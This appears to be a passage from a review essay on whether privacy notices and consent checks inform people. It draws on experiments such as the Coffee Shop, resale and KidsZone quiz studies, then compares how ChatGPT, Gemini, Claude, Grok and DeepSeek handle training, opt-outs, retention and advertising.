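| 2015 | 63% | 58% |

Among everyone asked, the share of people making the error fell and then rose again, staying above half throughout, although Turow and colleagues describe a steady fall.

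The questions have weaknesses. All six statements were false, so people who tend to agree with any survey statement counted as mistaken. The phrase "without my permission" is also ambiguous in a country where the law often treats continued use as permission. However, the 2005 survey left that phrase out, and 71% still answered incorrectly.

People who take the words "privacy policy" as a promise that the company keeps data to itself have little reason to open one. If they do, one box in a table may not change their minds. Martin (2014), in *Privacy Notices as Tabula Rasa*, likens notices to a blank slate for this reason. Turow and colleagues connect such mistakes to what psychologists call the "illusion of knowing", in which people think they understand something well when they don't.

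Expectations could produce errors that run mostly one way. Suppose a share *m* of people miss a term and answer from expectation, and a share *q* of those expect the protective answer. The rate of privacy-unsafe errors is then *m* × *q* when the policy is not protective, and the rate of privacy-safe errors is *m* × (1 − *q*) when it is. The Coffee Shop rates for selling were 35% unsafe and 7% safe, which give *m* = 42% and *q* = 83%. For visibility, the rates of 24% and 28% give *m* = 52% and *q* = 46%.

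On this account, the difference came from people's guesses. Five in six of those who missed the selling term assumed the company would not sell data, while guesses about visibility split almost evenly.

The calculation is only an illustration, because its two unknowns can be fitted to almost any pair of error rates. It also assumes that people are equally likely to miss a term whatever it says. To test the explanation, researchers would have to ask people what they expect from a new network and then show them its policy. The surveys offer indirect support, since respondents' expectations about sharing with other companies tended to fit the explanation. However, the surveys were from the United States, and the Coffee Shop participants were Austrian.

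None of these researchers repeated the Coffee Shop comparison. A direct replication would randomly give people a policy that allows selling or one that forbids it, and count the mistakes in each direction. Turow and colleagues could detect only privacy-unsafe errors, because anyone who rejected their false statement was right. The most protective-sounding result, from Strahilevitz and Kugler, concerns companies with a reputation. The one-way error about selling has a plausible cause, but the evidence for it in the form that Korunovska and colleagues measured still comes only from their modest sample.

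### Making people notice a sale

In the Coffee Shop experiment, secondary use hardly changed what people disclosed. The much larger experiment in *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* (Wu, 2025) gives a different impression. Wu had 1,188 people complete a personality test, then offered to buy their scores, with their names attached, for another participant in the study.

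Each person made four decisions under different conditions, in random order, and Wu carried out one of them. For each decision, participants marked which of five prices, from $0.01 to $2.99, they would accept. The actual price was drawn at random, so nobody could get a higher offer by rejecting prices they would accept. Otherwise, people who learned that their data could be resold might have asked for more money because the data seemed valuable rather than because they minded the resale.

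| What participants knew | Refused every price |
|---|---|
| One recipient, nothing said about resale | 21% |
| 30 recipients, nothing said about resale | 29% |
| One recipient who could profit from the data, no buyer mentioned | 37% |
| Recipients who could sell the data on (three versions) | 39–42% |

Of the participants, 23% would share their data with one recipient but refused once they knew that this person could sell it to a third party. Those still willing to share asked for about $0.39 more. Wu concludes that people object to others profiting from their data, apart from any worry about how many people see it. The third row of the table supports this, because refusals rose even though Wu had not mentioned anyone else who would get the data.

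The effect was smaller in participants' first decisions, when they had seen only one condition. Wu's regression implies that about 25% refused when Wu said nothing about resale and about 34% when resale was explicit. This nine-point gap is about half the gap across all decisions, and the prices did not differ. The smaller gap is probably the better guide to how people behave outside a laboratory, because someone signing up to a website normally sees only one condition too.

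Wu's result is compatible with the Coffee Shop result because Korunovska and colleagues changed what the policy allowed, while Wu changed how easily people could overlook resale when they decided.

Wu uses a formula to separate these. The cost that a person perceives in sharing data is

*v* + (1 − *θ*) × *o*,

where *v* is how much she minds others seeing the data, *o* is how much she minds others using it as an asset, and *θ* is her inattention to that use, from 0 for full awareness to 1 for none. A policy that permits selling gives her a reason to care about *o*. But if *θ* is close to 1, she will act almost as if *o* were zero, however much she would dislike the sale if she thought about it. A plain statement beside the offer brings *θ* down.

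Passing a quiz does not bring *θ* to zero. A Coffee Shop participant could correctly fill in the box about selling and no longer be thinking about it two pages later, when she chose a profile picture.

The two experiments' results are consistent on one point. In the Coffee Shop, secondary use lowered people's willingness to join when the public could not see their data, and the public could not see the data in any of Wu's conditions either. Visibility had the larger effect in the Coffee Shop, while resale had the larger effect in Wu's study. These results may not conflict, because Wu's 30 anonymous strangers are a much smaller audience than the general public, which includes a person's friends and employer. Wu also could not distinguish the effect of 30 recipients from that of resale in the first decisions.

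These experiments don't fully separate the effect of attention from the effect of content. People who read nothing about resale may have assumed there would be none, so the message may have changed their beliefs about the terms as well as their attention. The stakes also differed, since Wu's participants were selling real scores for cash and the Coffee Shop was fictional. An experiment that varied both the term and its prominence, with the same people and the same data, would show how much each contributes.

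Wu cites a 2019 study by Buckman and colleagues in which warning people that a third party might receive their data did not change their behavior. If Wu is right that people mind others profiting from their data more than they mind its exposure, that could explain why this warning had no effect, but none of these studies directly compared a message about profit with one about exposure.

Wu also points out that participants had reason to believe refusing would make a difference, because the recipient could not get their scores any other way. People who think companies already have their data may see no point in refusing, even if they notice the term and dislike it.

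### Control, trust and reassurance

Privacy measures can also change what people disclose without informing them about secondary use. Turow and colleagues describe experiments by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013), who found that people share more when they are confident that they control how their data are released and who can access them. Misplaced confidence can distract people from the possibility of unwanted uses.

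When a social network member limits her posts to friends, the company can still use them in the same ways, and she may post things she would otherwise have kept back. In Wu's terms, the friends-only setting lowers *v*, leaves *o* unchanged and may raise *θ*.

In *Privacy Decision-Making and the Effects of Privacy Choice Architecture*, Sprigman and Tontrup (2024) think that people judge companies as they would judge someone they meet, by whether they seem to mean well. In one experiment, they waited until participants believed that a study was over, then asked how they wanted to be paid. Participants were more likely to give their bank details if the researchers also offered an anonymous method, such as collecting cash, than if a bank transfer was the only choice.

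The researchers attribute this to trust, because the effect weakened when offering the anonymous method no longer looked like goodwill. Participants who learned that university rules required the researchers to offer it were significantly less likely to disclose their bank details, although they had the same choices.

A second experiment varied how trustworthy the researchers looked. Some participants received information about the researchers' university posts and past work, while others had only a research assistant's Gmail address. When participants could see the private payment option as a kindness, this information made no difference to how many disclosed their details. When they couldn't see it that way, those with only the Gmail address were less likely to disclose. The kindness had apparently stopped people from using better evidence about the researchers. This gives some support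 to the idea that Coffee Shop's boast about transparency made participants less cautious, though the boast was only a claim, while the payment option was a real choice.

Reassurance can also backfire. The American Marketing Association's *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (2023) summarises research by Brough, Norton, Sciarappa and John, who varied the visibility of a privacy notice in a field experiment. They found that a prominent notice with detailed protections could make customers warier of the company and drive them away. They compare this to seeing bulletproof windows on a house and wondering about the neighbourhood. A fall in sharing or buying after a notice appears therefore doesn't prove that people have understood its terms.

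## Testing understanding before accepting consent

A service could also check that people understand its notice before accepting their consent. Korunovska and colleagues suggested testing such a requirement, and Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) came close to doing so with an experiment in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*. They recruited 293 American parents of children aged three to eight to give feedback on KidsZone, a learning app. The parents imagined that their child wanted to use the app, went through its privacy policy, took a quiz and decided whether to consent.

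### Six versions of one policy

All the parents got the same policy of more than 1,000 words and had to scroll to the end. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of six designs:

- plain text
- text with the key passages highlighted
- highlighted text split over six pages, each of which stayed up for at least five seconds
- highlighted text with short plain-language explanations beside it
- highlighted text with explanations, split over six timed pages
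- plain text followed by seven illustrated slides that went over the main terms again, each for at least five seconds

The quiz had six multiple-choice questions, and parents could not look back at the policy. They needed five right answers to pass, which met the researchers' 80% threshold. In the designs with explanations or slides, parents who failed learned which answers were wrong, went over the material again and retook the same quiz. If they failed again, they could not consent. In the other three designs, parents took the quiz once and could consent whatever they scored.

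| Design | Median reading time | Passed first time | Passed within two attempts | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 10 seconds | 17% | no retake | 17% |
| Highlights | 8 seconds | 19% | no retake | 19% |
| Highlights, timed pages | 55 seconds | 31% | no retake | 24% |
| Highlights and explanations | 39 seconds | 21% | 35% | 41% |
| Highlights and explanations, timed pages | 51 seconds | 15% | 44% | 44% |
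| Plain text, then slides | 70 seconds | 42% | 54% | 31% |

The slides did best on the first attempt, followed by the timed pages without explanations. Neither did significantly better than plain text after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The slides' 24-point lead would be significant if it were the only comparison (p ≈ 0.01), so it is promising but not established. Parents in that group also encountered the main terms twice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from the effects of the pictures or the enforced wait.

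Highlighting alone made no visible difference, and explanations didn't help on the first attempt. On timed pages, parents who saw explanations passed half as often as those who did not, though this could be chance. Both groups spent about the same time reading, so the explanations may have distracted parents from the policy. In the eye-tracking study by Xiao and colleagues, people who looked at the policy for longer answered more questions correctly (r = 0.33). This fits the idea that time matters more than layout, although people who care more about understanding may also look for longer.

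The delay was modest. The median parent spent about two minutes on the plain policy and the quiz, and slides or timed highlights added 30 to 40 seconds. A retake took 1 to 2.5 minutes.

Drop-out is harder to assess. Of the 1,207 people who began the study, 914 did not finish. Most left near the beginning, but Ma and colleagues do not report drop-out for each design, so the slower versions may have driven some people away. The final groups were similar in size, and the largest was the one with timed pages, explanations and a retake, which is some evidence against this.

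### The second attempt

Of the 113 parents who retook the quiz, 75 (66%) improved their score, but only 29 (26%) passed. Among parents who saw the explanations on timed pages, 34% passed, compared with 18% of those who saw them on a single page and 21% of those who saw slides. The timed-page group also spent much longer on the material the second time, with a median of 80 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for the single page and 21 seconds for slides.

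Part of the improvement probably came from guessing. Parents knew which answers had been wrong, and most questions had four options, so guessing among the remaining three would correct about a third of the mistakes. Parents corrected between 45% and 52%. They therefore seem to have learned something from rereading, but the 66% figure probably overstates how much.

### Nearly everyone consented

In the three designs without a gate, 107 of the 110 parents who scored below the threshold consented (97.3%), as did 31 of the 32 who passed (96.9%). Of the parents who consented, 22% had passed the quiz, the same share as among all parents in these designs. Their consent therefore did not indicate whether they had understood the policy.

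Parents consented even after the researchers had told them the correct answers, so this doesn't show that they consented because they misunderstood. The policy was also fairly protective. For instance, it promised to ask parents before collecting a location precise enough to identify a street address. No real child's data was at stake. When almost everyone consents, understanding can make little difference, so a policy with a term that many parents would reject would have been a better test. Even then, the effect might be small, since most people who correctly understood the least protective Coffee Shop policy still registered.

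### What a passed quiz shows

Parents took the quiz immediately after reading, so a pass may reflect only short-term recall. The retakes suggest that some of this knowledge was fragile. Parents had just learned which of their answers were right and which were wrong, yet they changed about a fifth of their right answers to wrong ones in the design with the best recovery, and more in the other two. They had either guessed the first time or already forgotten.

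Parents may also have answered from general knowledge. Those who saw plain text read it for a median of ten seconds and got 52% of the questions right, compared with about 24% expected from random guessing. Some wrong options were easy to rule out, such as clearing the browser history to delete a child's data from KidsZone.

The hardest question was about disputes, which the policy required to be settled by a private arbitrator instead of a court. Only 32% answered it correctly on the first attempt, and of those who missed it and retook the test, 69% got it wrong again. Most parents probably expected to be able to go to court, so these errors fit the earlier evidence that people fill gaps in their reading with what they expect. In the exit survey, about 85% said they understood the app's privacy terms, although only a third of all parents ever passed the test.

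Chatbot users might do worse on a similar quiz, because a parent choosing for a child has more reason to be careful than an adult trying out a chatbot. But the parents were only imagining the choice, and someone with a real medical question has more to lose. Timing is probably the bigger difference. The parents decided once, about a fairly predictable set of details such as a child's name and birth date. Chatbot users can't learn from a quiz at sign-up whether a letter or contract they come across later is safe to paste in.

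### Prompts inside the conversation

Several researchers have instead shown the warning when users are about to share information. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) had ten computer science students work through emails, contracts and similar documents in a simulated ChatGPT. In a second session, a panel appeared whenever the students tried to send details such as names or social security numbers. The panel let them mask these details and included a shortcut to the setting for model training.

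Without the panel, nobody opened the privacy settings or masked anything with placeholders or fake details. With it, eight of the ten masked at least some of the flagged details. Four opted out of training and five went on sharing. One of those five had said she would opt out, but changed her mind after reading the setting's description, which was modelled on ChatGPT's. Another student opted out and then stopped masking, because he trusted the company's promise not to train on his chats.

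The students relied heavily on what the panel flagged. Four noticed other sensitive details, such as a bank account number, or suspected there were some, but did nothing about them. The documents were also invented. Everyone used the panel in the second session, so practice could explain part of the change.

*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned 188 American adults to different privacy controls. A chatbot interviewed them about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, one group could edit the transcript freely, another could also see identifying details that an AI model had flagged, with one-click replacements, and a third could not edit. People who saw the flags removed 41.2% of the identifying details. Free editing alone slightly increased the number of identifying details, because some people expanded their answers while editing.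 Both editing groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much they had protected.

Warnings seem to do less when they don't come with an easy action. In *Safety Nudges*, a two-week field study, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude a browser extension that flagged 14 kinds of problem, including the mishandling of private information. The flags were hidden in the first week and visible in the second. Afterwards, 44 participants said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But participants questioned or checked 10.8% of the flagged replies when the flags were visible and 8.7% when they were hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant.

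That measure covers how users treated the chatbot's answers, so it doesn't show whether they shared less information. Privacy was also a small part of the study. Only six participants said the tool had made privacy risks more visible, and they rated 8 of 18 privacy flags as helpful.

Prompts may not teach people much about training, either. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, surveyed the same ten students at least a week after the second session. All ten described ways of masking details, compared with three before the study. Only one mentioned opting out of training, and he had known about it beforehand. The other three who had opted out during the session did not mention it. They may not have forgotten, since the question asked only what they could do to protect sensitive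 information. But masking had made more of an impression.

### The case for checking

The best argument for improved notices is that a company can check whether people understand a few important terms at modest cost. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) argue that the law should require actual comprehension instead of notice and assent. They note that companies already use similar checks in online ethics training. Frischmann and Rajtmajer were also involved in the KidsZone experiment.

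European law already requires a company to be able to prove that someone consented. If it also had to prove that the person understood what they agreed to, it would have a reason to explain an unpopular term properly or drop it. Currently, a confusing notice does the company little harm as long as people click to accept.

Chatbots are a promising place to try this because many people use one service heavily. A provider could ask a single question about whether it may train on the user's chats, explain the answer to anyone who gets it wrong, and ask again. People who already know the answer would lose only a few seconds. The provider could later remind users when they are about to send something sensitive. None of these studies tested the question and the reminder together, but the slide recap and the flagged transcripts give some reason to think each could help.

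### Delay, repetition and incentives

A check that blocks people is much more burdensome than one that only informs them. In the three gated designs, 84 of the 151 parents (56%) could not consent after two attempts. A real service would have to turn such people away, let them keep guessing or make the quiz easier. The burden might also fall unevenly. Only 12% of parents with no more than a high-school education passed on their first attempt, compared with 32% of those with a graduate degree, although the study was not designed to compare these groups.

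A two-minute check takes little time for one chatbot, but repeating it for the 1,462 websites in McDonald and Cranor's estimate would take about 49 hours a year. Frischmann and Rajtmajer propose further research in five contexts where they see a strong case for such checks. Limiting checks to certain contexts is more realistic than using them everywhere.

People can also start to ignore frequent prompts. The Safety Nudges extension flagged 44% of replies in the second week, and Elangovan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings. Of the ten students who used the masking panel, two found its repeated appearances tedious, and only one read any of its answers to common privacy questions. No study here followed people long enough to show whether they would still respond to a prompt after months of use.

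Warning prompts can reassure people too much. One participant in the Safety Nudges study felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". A chatbot user might similarly assume that a message is safe to send because no privacy warning appeared, although the detector may have missed something.

The provider's incentives may be the hardest problem. A company that wants conversations for training gains little by interrupting users to remind them of it. If the law required a quiz, the company could make it an easy one. In the KidsZone experiment, 78% of parents knew how to have their child's data deleted, while 32% knew about arbitration, so a company could raise its pass rate by leaving out the arbitration question. A passed quiz would also help the company in a dispute, because a user who had correctly answered a question about training would find it harder to complain later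 that she didn't know. Corren (2023) argues in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* that consent shifts the work of gathering information, and eventually liability for bad results, from firms to individuals.

Independent tools avoid some of this conflict, but they can create other privacy risks. By default, Safety Nudges sent ChatGPT conversations to an Anthropic model and Claude conversations to an OpenAI model for checking, so a second AI company received the text. The students' masking panel avoided that problem by running its detector inside the browser, but it recognised only six kinds of detail in documents the researchers prepared.

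## What chatbot providers' terms say about training

The KidsZone parents had one policy to read, and the quiz directed them to the six parts that mattered. Chatbot users have to work out for themselves what to ask, including whether the company trains on their chats, whether they can stop it, and what they lose by opting out. They also need to find out how long the company keeps the chats, who can read them, and whether the chats affect the ads they see, and the answers are often in separate documents.

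### Six American companies in 2025

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 documents covering the chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies together have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to anything that covered the company's chatbot. They also opened an account with each chatbot and collected the documents linked at sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings.

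King and colleagues then coded the documents, labelling passages by topic to compare the companies. Most of the topics came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the broadest of the American state privacy laws. It requires a company to list in its privacy policy the kinds of personal information it collects, where it gets them, why it collects them and who else receives them. The team took other topics from the GDPR and added its own for practices specific to AI, such as training. A second team member checked each person's labels.

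The California law does not forbid companies from collecting personal data, so the study is better evidence of how well companies describe their training than of whether they have a legal basis for it. In Europe, companies do not necessarily claim to have users' consent. Every company in the sample that mentioned the GDPR cited legitimate interests as its ground for collecting data.

King and colleagues conclude that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy does not mention AI training and which their table marks as "Not Specified". They rely instead on a notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot that the company may keep users' interactions to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". Their reading of the notice is reasonable, but it makes Amazon a probable case, while the other five are documented.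 The count of six includes Anthropic because it switched to opt-out in September 2025. In May of that year, it still trained only on the chats of users who had opted in.

OpenAI and Microsoft told users how to opt out of training, while the researchers found no clear way to do so at Meta or Amazon. The researchers contradict themselves on Google, listing an opt-out in their table but saying in their text that it offers no clear way to opt out. Google does have a setting that stops training, but its name does not mention training, which may explain the inconsistency.

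Retention periods varied widely. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chose three or 36 months, and kept chats for three years if its reviewers had read them. After its switch, Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for up to five years otherwise. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Meta said it keeps information for as long as it needs it to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or others' interests, so a user can't tell when Meta will delete a particular chat.

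The companies also differed in how they treated children. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, although it did not check their ages. Microsoft accepted them but did not train on their chats, and Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI allowed users from the age of 13 and had no separate rule about training on their chats. King and colleagues infer that these three companies probably trained on teenagers' chats as they did on everyone else's. This is plausible, but it rests only on the absence of a separate rule.

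Only Microsoft said it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and other identifying details from chats before training. It also said it blurs faces in images and does not train on the contents of uploaded files. OpenAI and Anthropic said they may remove identifying details, and the other three made no such commitment. Even if a company removes these details thoroughly, someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job in a conversation may still be identifiable.

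A user who read only the main privacy policy would have missed much of this, because in nearly every case the linked documents described practices that the main policy left out. For OpenAI, the researchers needed six documents: the privacy policy, a data processing addendum and four FAQ pages. They also point out that most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not to the linked documents.

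### Settings that come with conditions

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, examined in more detail what happens when a user tries to opt out. Christakis collected the terms, help pages and settings screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek between 1 and 23 February 2026. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's xAI and also runs inside the social network X. DeepSeek comes from a Chinese company of the same name.

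ChatGPT had the simplest opt-out. Users could turn off a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone" and keep their chat history. King and colleagues object that this label makes people feel guilty about refusing, though the text beside the switch tells users that OpenAI will train on their content.

On Gemini, the Keep Activity setting controlled both training and chat history. If a user turned it off, Google stopped training on her new chats, but it also stopped saving them for longer than 72 hours. Someone who wanted to reread a conversation about her treatment a week later therefore had a reason to leave the setting on, whatever she thought about training. The EDPB's guidelines on consent require a separate opt-in for each purpose, so Google could hardly treat this setting as consent to training. That requirement does not apply if Google relies on legitimate interests instead.

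Claude's training switch also determined how long conversations were kept, up to five years if it was on and 30 days if it was off. A user who leaves it on to help improve Claude may not realise that she has also agreed to much longer storage. Deleting a conversation overrides the five-year period.

Grok had separate controls on X and on its own website. In January 2026, X revised its terms of service to give itself a licence to use people's prompts and Grok's answers "for any purpose", including training. According to Christakis, this licence appears to undercut the opt-out. DeepSeek's policy mentioned a right to opt out, but Christakis found no clear description of where to do so or what opting out would change.

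Opting out also doesn't end every use of a user's chats. Anthropic may still train the models that detect harmful content on chats that its safety software flags, and most of the other companies reserve similar rights. A promise not to train on users' chats is therefore narrower than it sounds, because it covers only the company's general models. Many users would probably still want a company to look into threats or fraud.

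The least obvious exception is for feedback. If a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a ChatGPT or Grok answer, OpenAI or xAI may train on the whole conversation, even if she has opted out. Google's promise not to train on chats when Keep Activity is off also applies only if the user submits no feedback. The rule is defensible because a person who rates an answer presumably wants the company to learn from the rating, but she may not expect it to learn from everything else she typed.

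### Human readers

All five companies let people read some chats, for instance to check the quality of answers or investigate misuse. Google was the most direct, telling users on its Gemini privacy page not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Christakis found no equally prominent warning from the other four, which mostly explained human review in their policies and help pages.

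Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before a reviewer reads it, and Anthropic removes the link to the user's identity. OpenAI's staff and contractors sign confidentiality agreements. These measures don't hide what people write about themselves in their chats. King and colleagues cite a *Business Insider* investigation in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they obtained.

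Google keeps human-reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years, and the scores its safety software gave them for up to seven. Users cannot usefully take these periods into account, because they normally cannot find out whether a reviewer has read their chats or a program has flagged them.

### Advertising from past chats

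On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with signed-in American adults on its free plan and on Go, one of its paid plans. The advertisements appear below the answers. By default, OpenAI chooses them using the current conversation and the person's earlier interactions with advertisements. If ChatGPT's memory is on, OpenAI may also use past chats and stored memories. If a user turns personalisation off, OpenAI uses only the current conversation.

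OpenAI says that advertisers do not see the chats and receive only aggregate figures, and that it does not place advertisements near sensitive topics such as health and politics. But as Christakis notes, OpenAI has not clearly ruled out using a conversation about health to choose advertisements shown elsewhere.

Advertising is a secondary use with its own setting. Someone who turns off training may think OpenAI will use her chats only to answer her, but it may still use them to help decide which products to show her.

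In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, though it said it would explain its reasons if it ever reconsidered. Google said it did not use Gemini chats to choose ads and had no plans for ads in Gemini, although *Adweek* had reported in December that Google was telling advertisers to expect them in 2026. Neither xAI nor DeepSeek disclosed ads inside its chatbot, but Musk had said in August 2025 that marketers would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions.

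### Personal and business accounts

These defaults apply to personal accounts. When a company buys a chatbot for its employees, the provider usually does not train on their chats unless the company opts in. Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026), a comparison of 13 chatbots by a firm that sells privacy services, reports this pattern at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Mistral, among others.

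OpenAI trains by default on chats from its paid personal plans, ChatGPT Plus and Pro, and Anthropic does the same with Claude Pro and Max. An employee who knows that the provider does not train on chats from her business account at work could easily assume the same of the chatbot she pays for at home, which has the same name and looks the same.

The business terms also show that providers can run these chatbots without training on what people type, though training on personal chats may well improve later models.

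### How the terms changed during 2026

The first three columns of terms below come from Christakis and show the terms as of February 2026. The last column comes from Incogni's comparison, which includes a policy change from July 2026.

| Chatbot | Training on personal chats by default | Condition attached to opting out | Advertisements in chats | Opt-out later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | A feedback click lets OpenAI train on that chat | US test on two plans | Simple switch |
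| Gemini | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Google stops saving chat history | None | Switch, with the same loss of history |
| Claude | Yes | Anthropic may still use flagged chats for safety models | None | Simple switch |
| Grok | Yes | A feedback click lets xAI train on that chat | None disclosed | Simple switch |
| DeepSeek | Policy allows training, default unclear | Unclear | None disclosed | Simple switch |

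Christakis and Incogni differ most clearly on DeepSeek. In February, Christakis could not find a clear description of the opt-out, but Incogni later found a simple switch. Either DeepSeek added the switch in between, or it already existed and the documents did not explain it.

Claude's terms are more confusing. According to Incogni, Anthropic's documentation in March 2026 still described training as happening if the user chose to allow it, and the July update changed this to training unless the user opts out. But King and colleagues and Christakis both date the change of default to September 2025. Most likely, the setting changed first and the wording changed later. When a setting is on by default, a company can describe users who leave it on as having allowed training or as not having objected, and the first description sounds much more like consent.

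Christakis left out Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI because both are built into other products. Incogni found that Copilot had a simple switch to control training. Meta told users they could object to training but did not explain how, only a slight improvement on what King and colleagues had found a year earlier. Users of Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, had to email the company and prove their identity.

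Incogni lists ChatGPT and Claude among the chatbots whose opt-out involves "no trade-off". This is true of the switch itself, but Incogni leaves out the rule about feedback. The firm also has a commercial interest in people worrying about their privacy. That matters more for its overall risk scores, which depend on how it weights 11 criteria, than for its report of whether a switch exists.

Comparisons of chatbot providers' terms go out of date quickly. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, found 22 versions of OpenAI's privacy policy between February 2021 and June 2025, or about one every two and a half months. Even a person who read the policy carefully when signing up would soon have been relying on an outdated version.

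### One chat and three clicks

Suppose a woman with a personal ChatGPT account turns off "Improve the model for everyone". She then describes a rash, her medication and her worries about her job, and asks what to do. The answer is helpful, so she clicks the thumbs-up button. Later, she feels uneasy about sharing so much and deletes the chat.

At the first step, OpenAI says that her new chats will stay in her history and that it will not use them to train its models. The switch does not stop OpenAI's staff from reviewing a chat for misuse, or turn off personalised advertisements if she is in the advertising test.

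Giving feedback on the answer partly undoes her opt-out. According to OpenAI's page on how it uses data, people who have opted out can still give feedback, but OpenAI may then train on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback". That includes the details about her medication and her job, as well as the answer she liked. The switch still shows that training is off.

It is harder to establish what the third step, deleting the chat, achieves. For voice chats, OpenAI says it schedules the recordings for deletion within 30 days after a user deletes the chat, unless it needs to keep them for security or legal reasons. But its sentence about feedback makes no exception for chats that the user later deletes, and Christakis found no clearly stated retention period for chats that people have reviewed. A user who gave a thumbs-up therefore can't tell from these terms whether OpenAI also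 discards a copy it has already set aside because of that feedback. If OpenAI has already trained a model on the chat, deleting the chat doesn't undo that training.

Anthropic is more specific about deletion, though its terms leave a similar gap. It removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days but keeps feedback data for up to five years. A user cannot tell from these periods alone which one applies to a chat she rated and then deleted. On Gemini, the outcome would depend on whether a reviewer had read the chat before she deleted it.

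The woman could have read the training switch correctly and still made a mistake about this chat that put her privacy at risk. She would have passed a quiz that asked only whether training was on or off.

### What companies do with the rights they reserve

These documents show what companies reserve the right to do, not what they do. OpenAI's terms let it train on a conversation that a user has rated, but it might discard most such conversations as useless. King and colleagues sometimes treat the two as the same. They write that a company that says it "may" train on personal content is doing so unless it explicitly rules it out. A policy alone cannot establish that, because lawyers have good reason to reserve rights that the company might need only later. Christakis is more careful and states that the study does not audit what happens inside the companies.

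A company may also share data in ways its privacy policy barely mentions. For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots in April 2026 and recorded the data that left the browser. Seventeen sent information to at least one outside company. Three smaller services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors saw. Their privacy policies named some of the outside companies they used but left out Clarity.

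Jazlan and colleagues found that the better-known chatbots did not send whole prompts to outside companies, although Claude put a keyword from the prompt into the page title, which then reached the supplier of its customer-support tool. They also found that Anthropic's policy listed a broad range of such recipients. They used one prompt and one browser, so they could have missed some sharing. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites and apps of nine prominent services and found that several passed chat titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies, often with information that identified the user.

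This kind of test works because the data passes through the user's own browser or phone. Training happens on the provider's computers, where outside researchers cannot observe it, so users must rely mostly on what the company says about it.

### Next to the Coffee Shop table

The Coffee Shop table used only a tick or an empty box to show whether the company could sell people's data, but about a third of the people whose policy allowed this still got the answer wrong.

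Whether OpenAI may train on a given ChatGPT chat depends on whether the account is personal or business, whether the user has turned training off or rated an answer, and whether the chat was temporary. OpenAI excludes temporary chats from training and deletes them within 30 days. Users could not learn all this from a single checkbox. In King and colleagues' study, OpenAI's terms ran to six documents. Tao and colleagues counted 24 help articles about privacy from Anthropic alone, in addition to its policy.

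The main policies are long too. Tao and colleagues found that 74 versions from nine companies averaged 3,346 words, which takes about 13 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. McDonald and Cranor assumed the same reading speed, and Social Media Lab's *I Have Read and Agreed to the Terms…* uses it for the terms of social networks.

| Policy | Average length across versions up to mid-2025 | Reading time at 250 words a minute |
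|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2,797 words | 11 minutes |
| DeepSeek | 3,625 words | 15 minutes |
| Anthropic | 3,768 words | 15 minutes |
| xAI | 5,646 words | 23 minutes |

Later figures are higher, partly because the earlier ones average in older, shorter versions of the policies. Project Liberty's *Your AI chatbot history is being collected and used* (2026) gives about 3,000 words for OpenAI (12 minutes) and 5,000 for Anthropic (20 minutes) in January 2026. By September, the reading time for leading chatbots was more than 20 minutes, according to Cawley's *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read* (2026). None of the times in the table includes the help pages, where companies often put the details about training.

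Actual reading times are probably longer, because 250 words a minute is optimistic for text this difficult. Tao and colleagues estimate that the typical policy in 2025 required nearly 16 years of schooling to understand. They also found that three-quarters of the sentences contained at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes". That is only slightly above the earlier figure of 72% for ordinary software policies, although they describe the chatbot policies as vaguer.

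Word counts exaggerate the difference from the Coffee Shop in one way, because users can turn off a setting without reading 3,000 words. King and colleagues note that some of the pages linked from the chat window were clearer and simpler than the main policy. A user who finds the right page can learn from a few lines what the default is and how to change it, though she would still have to know to look for exceptions.

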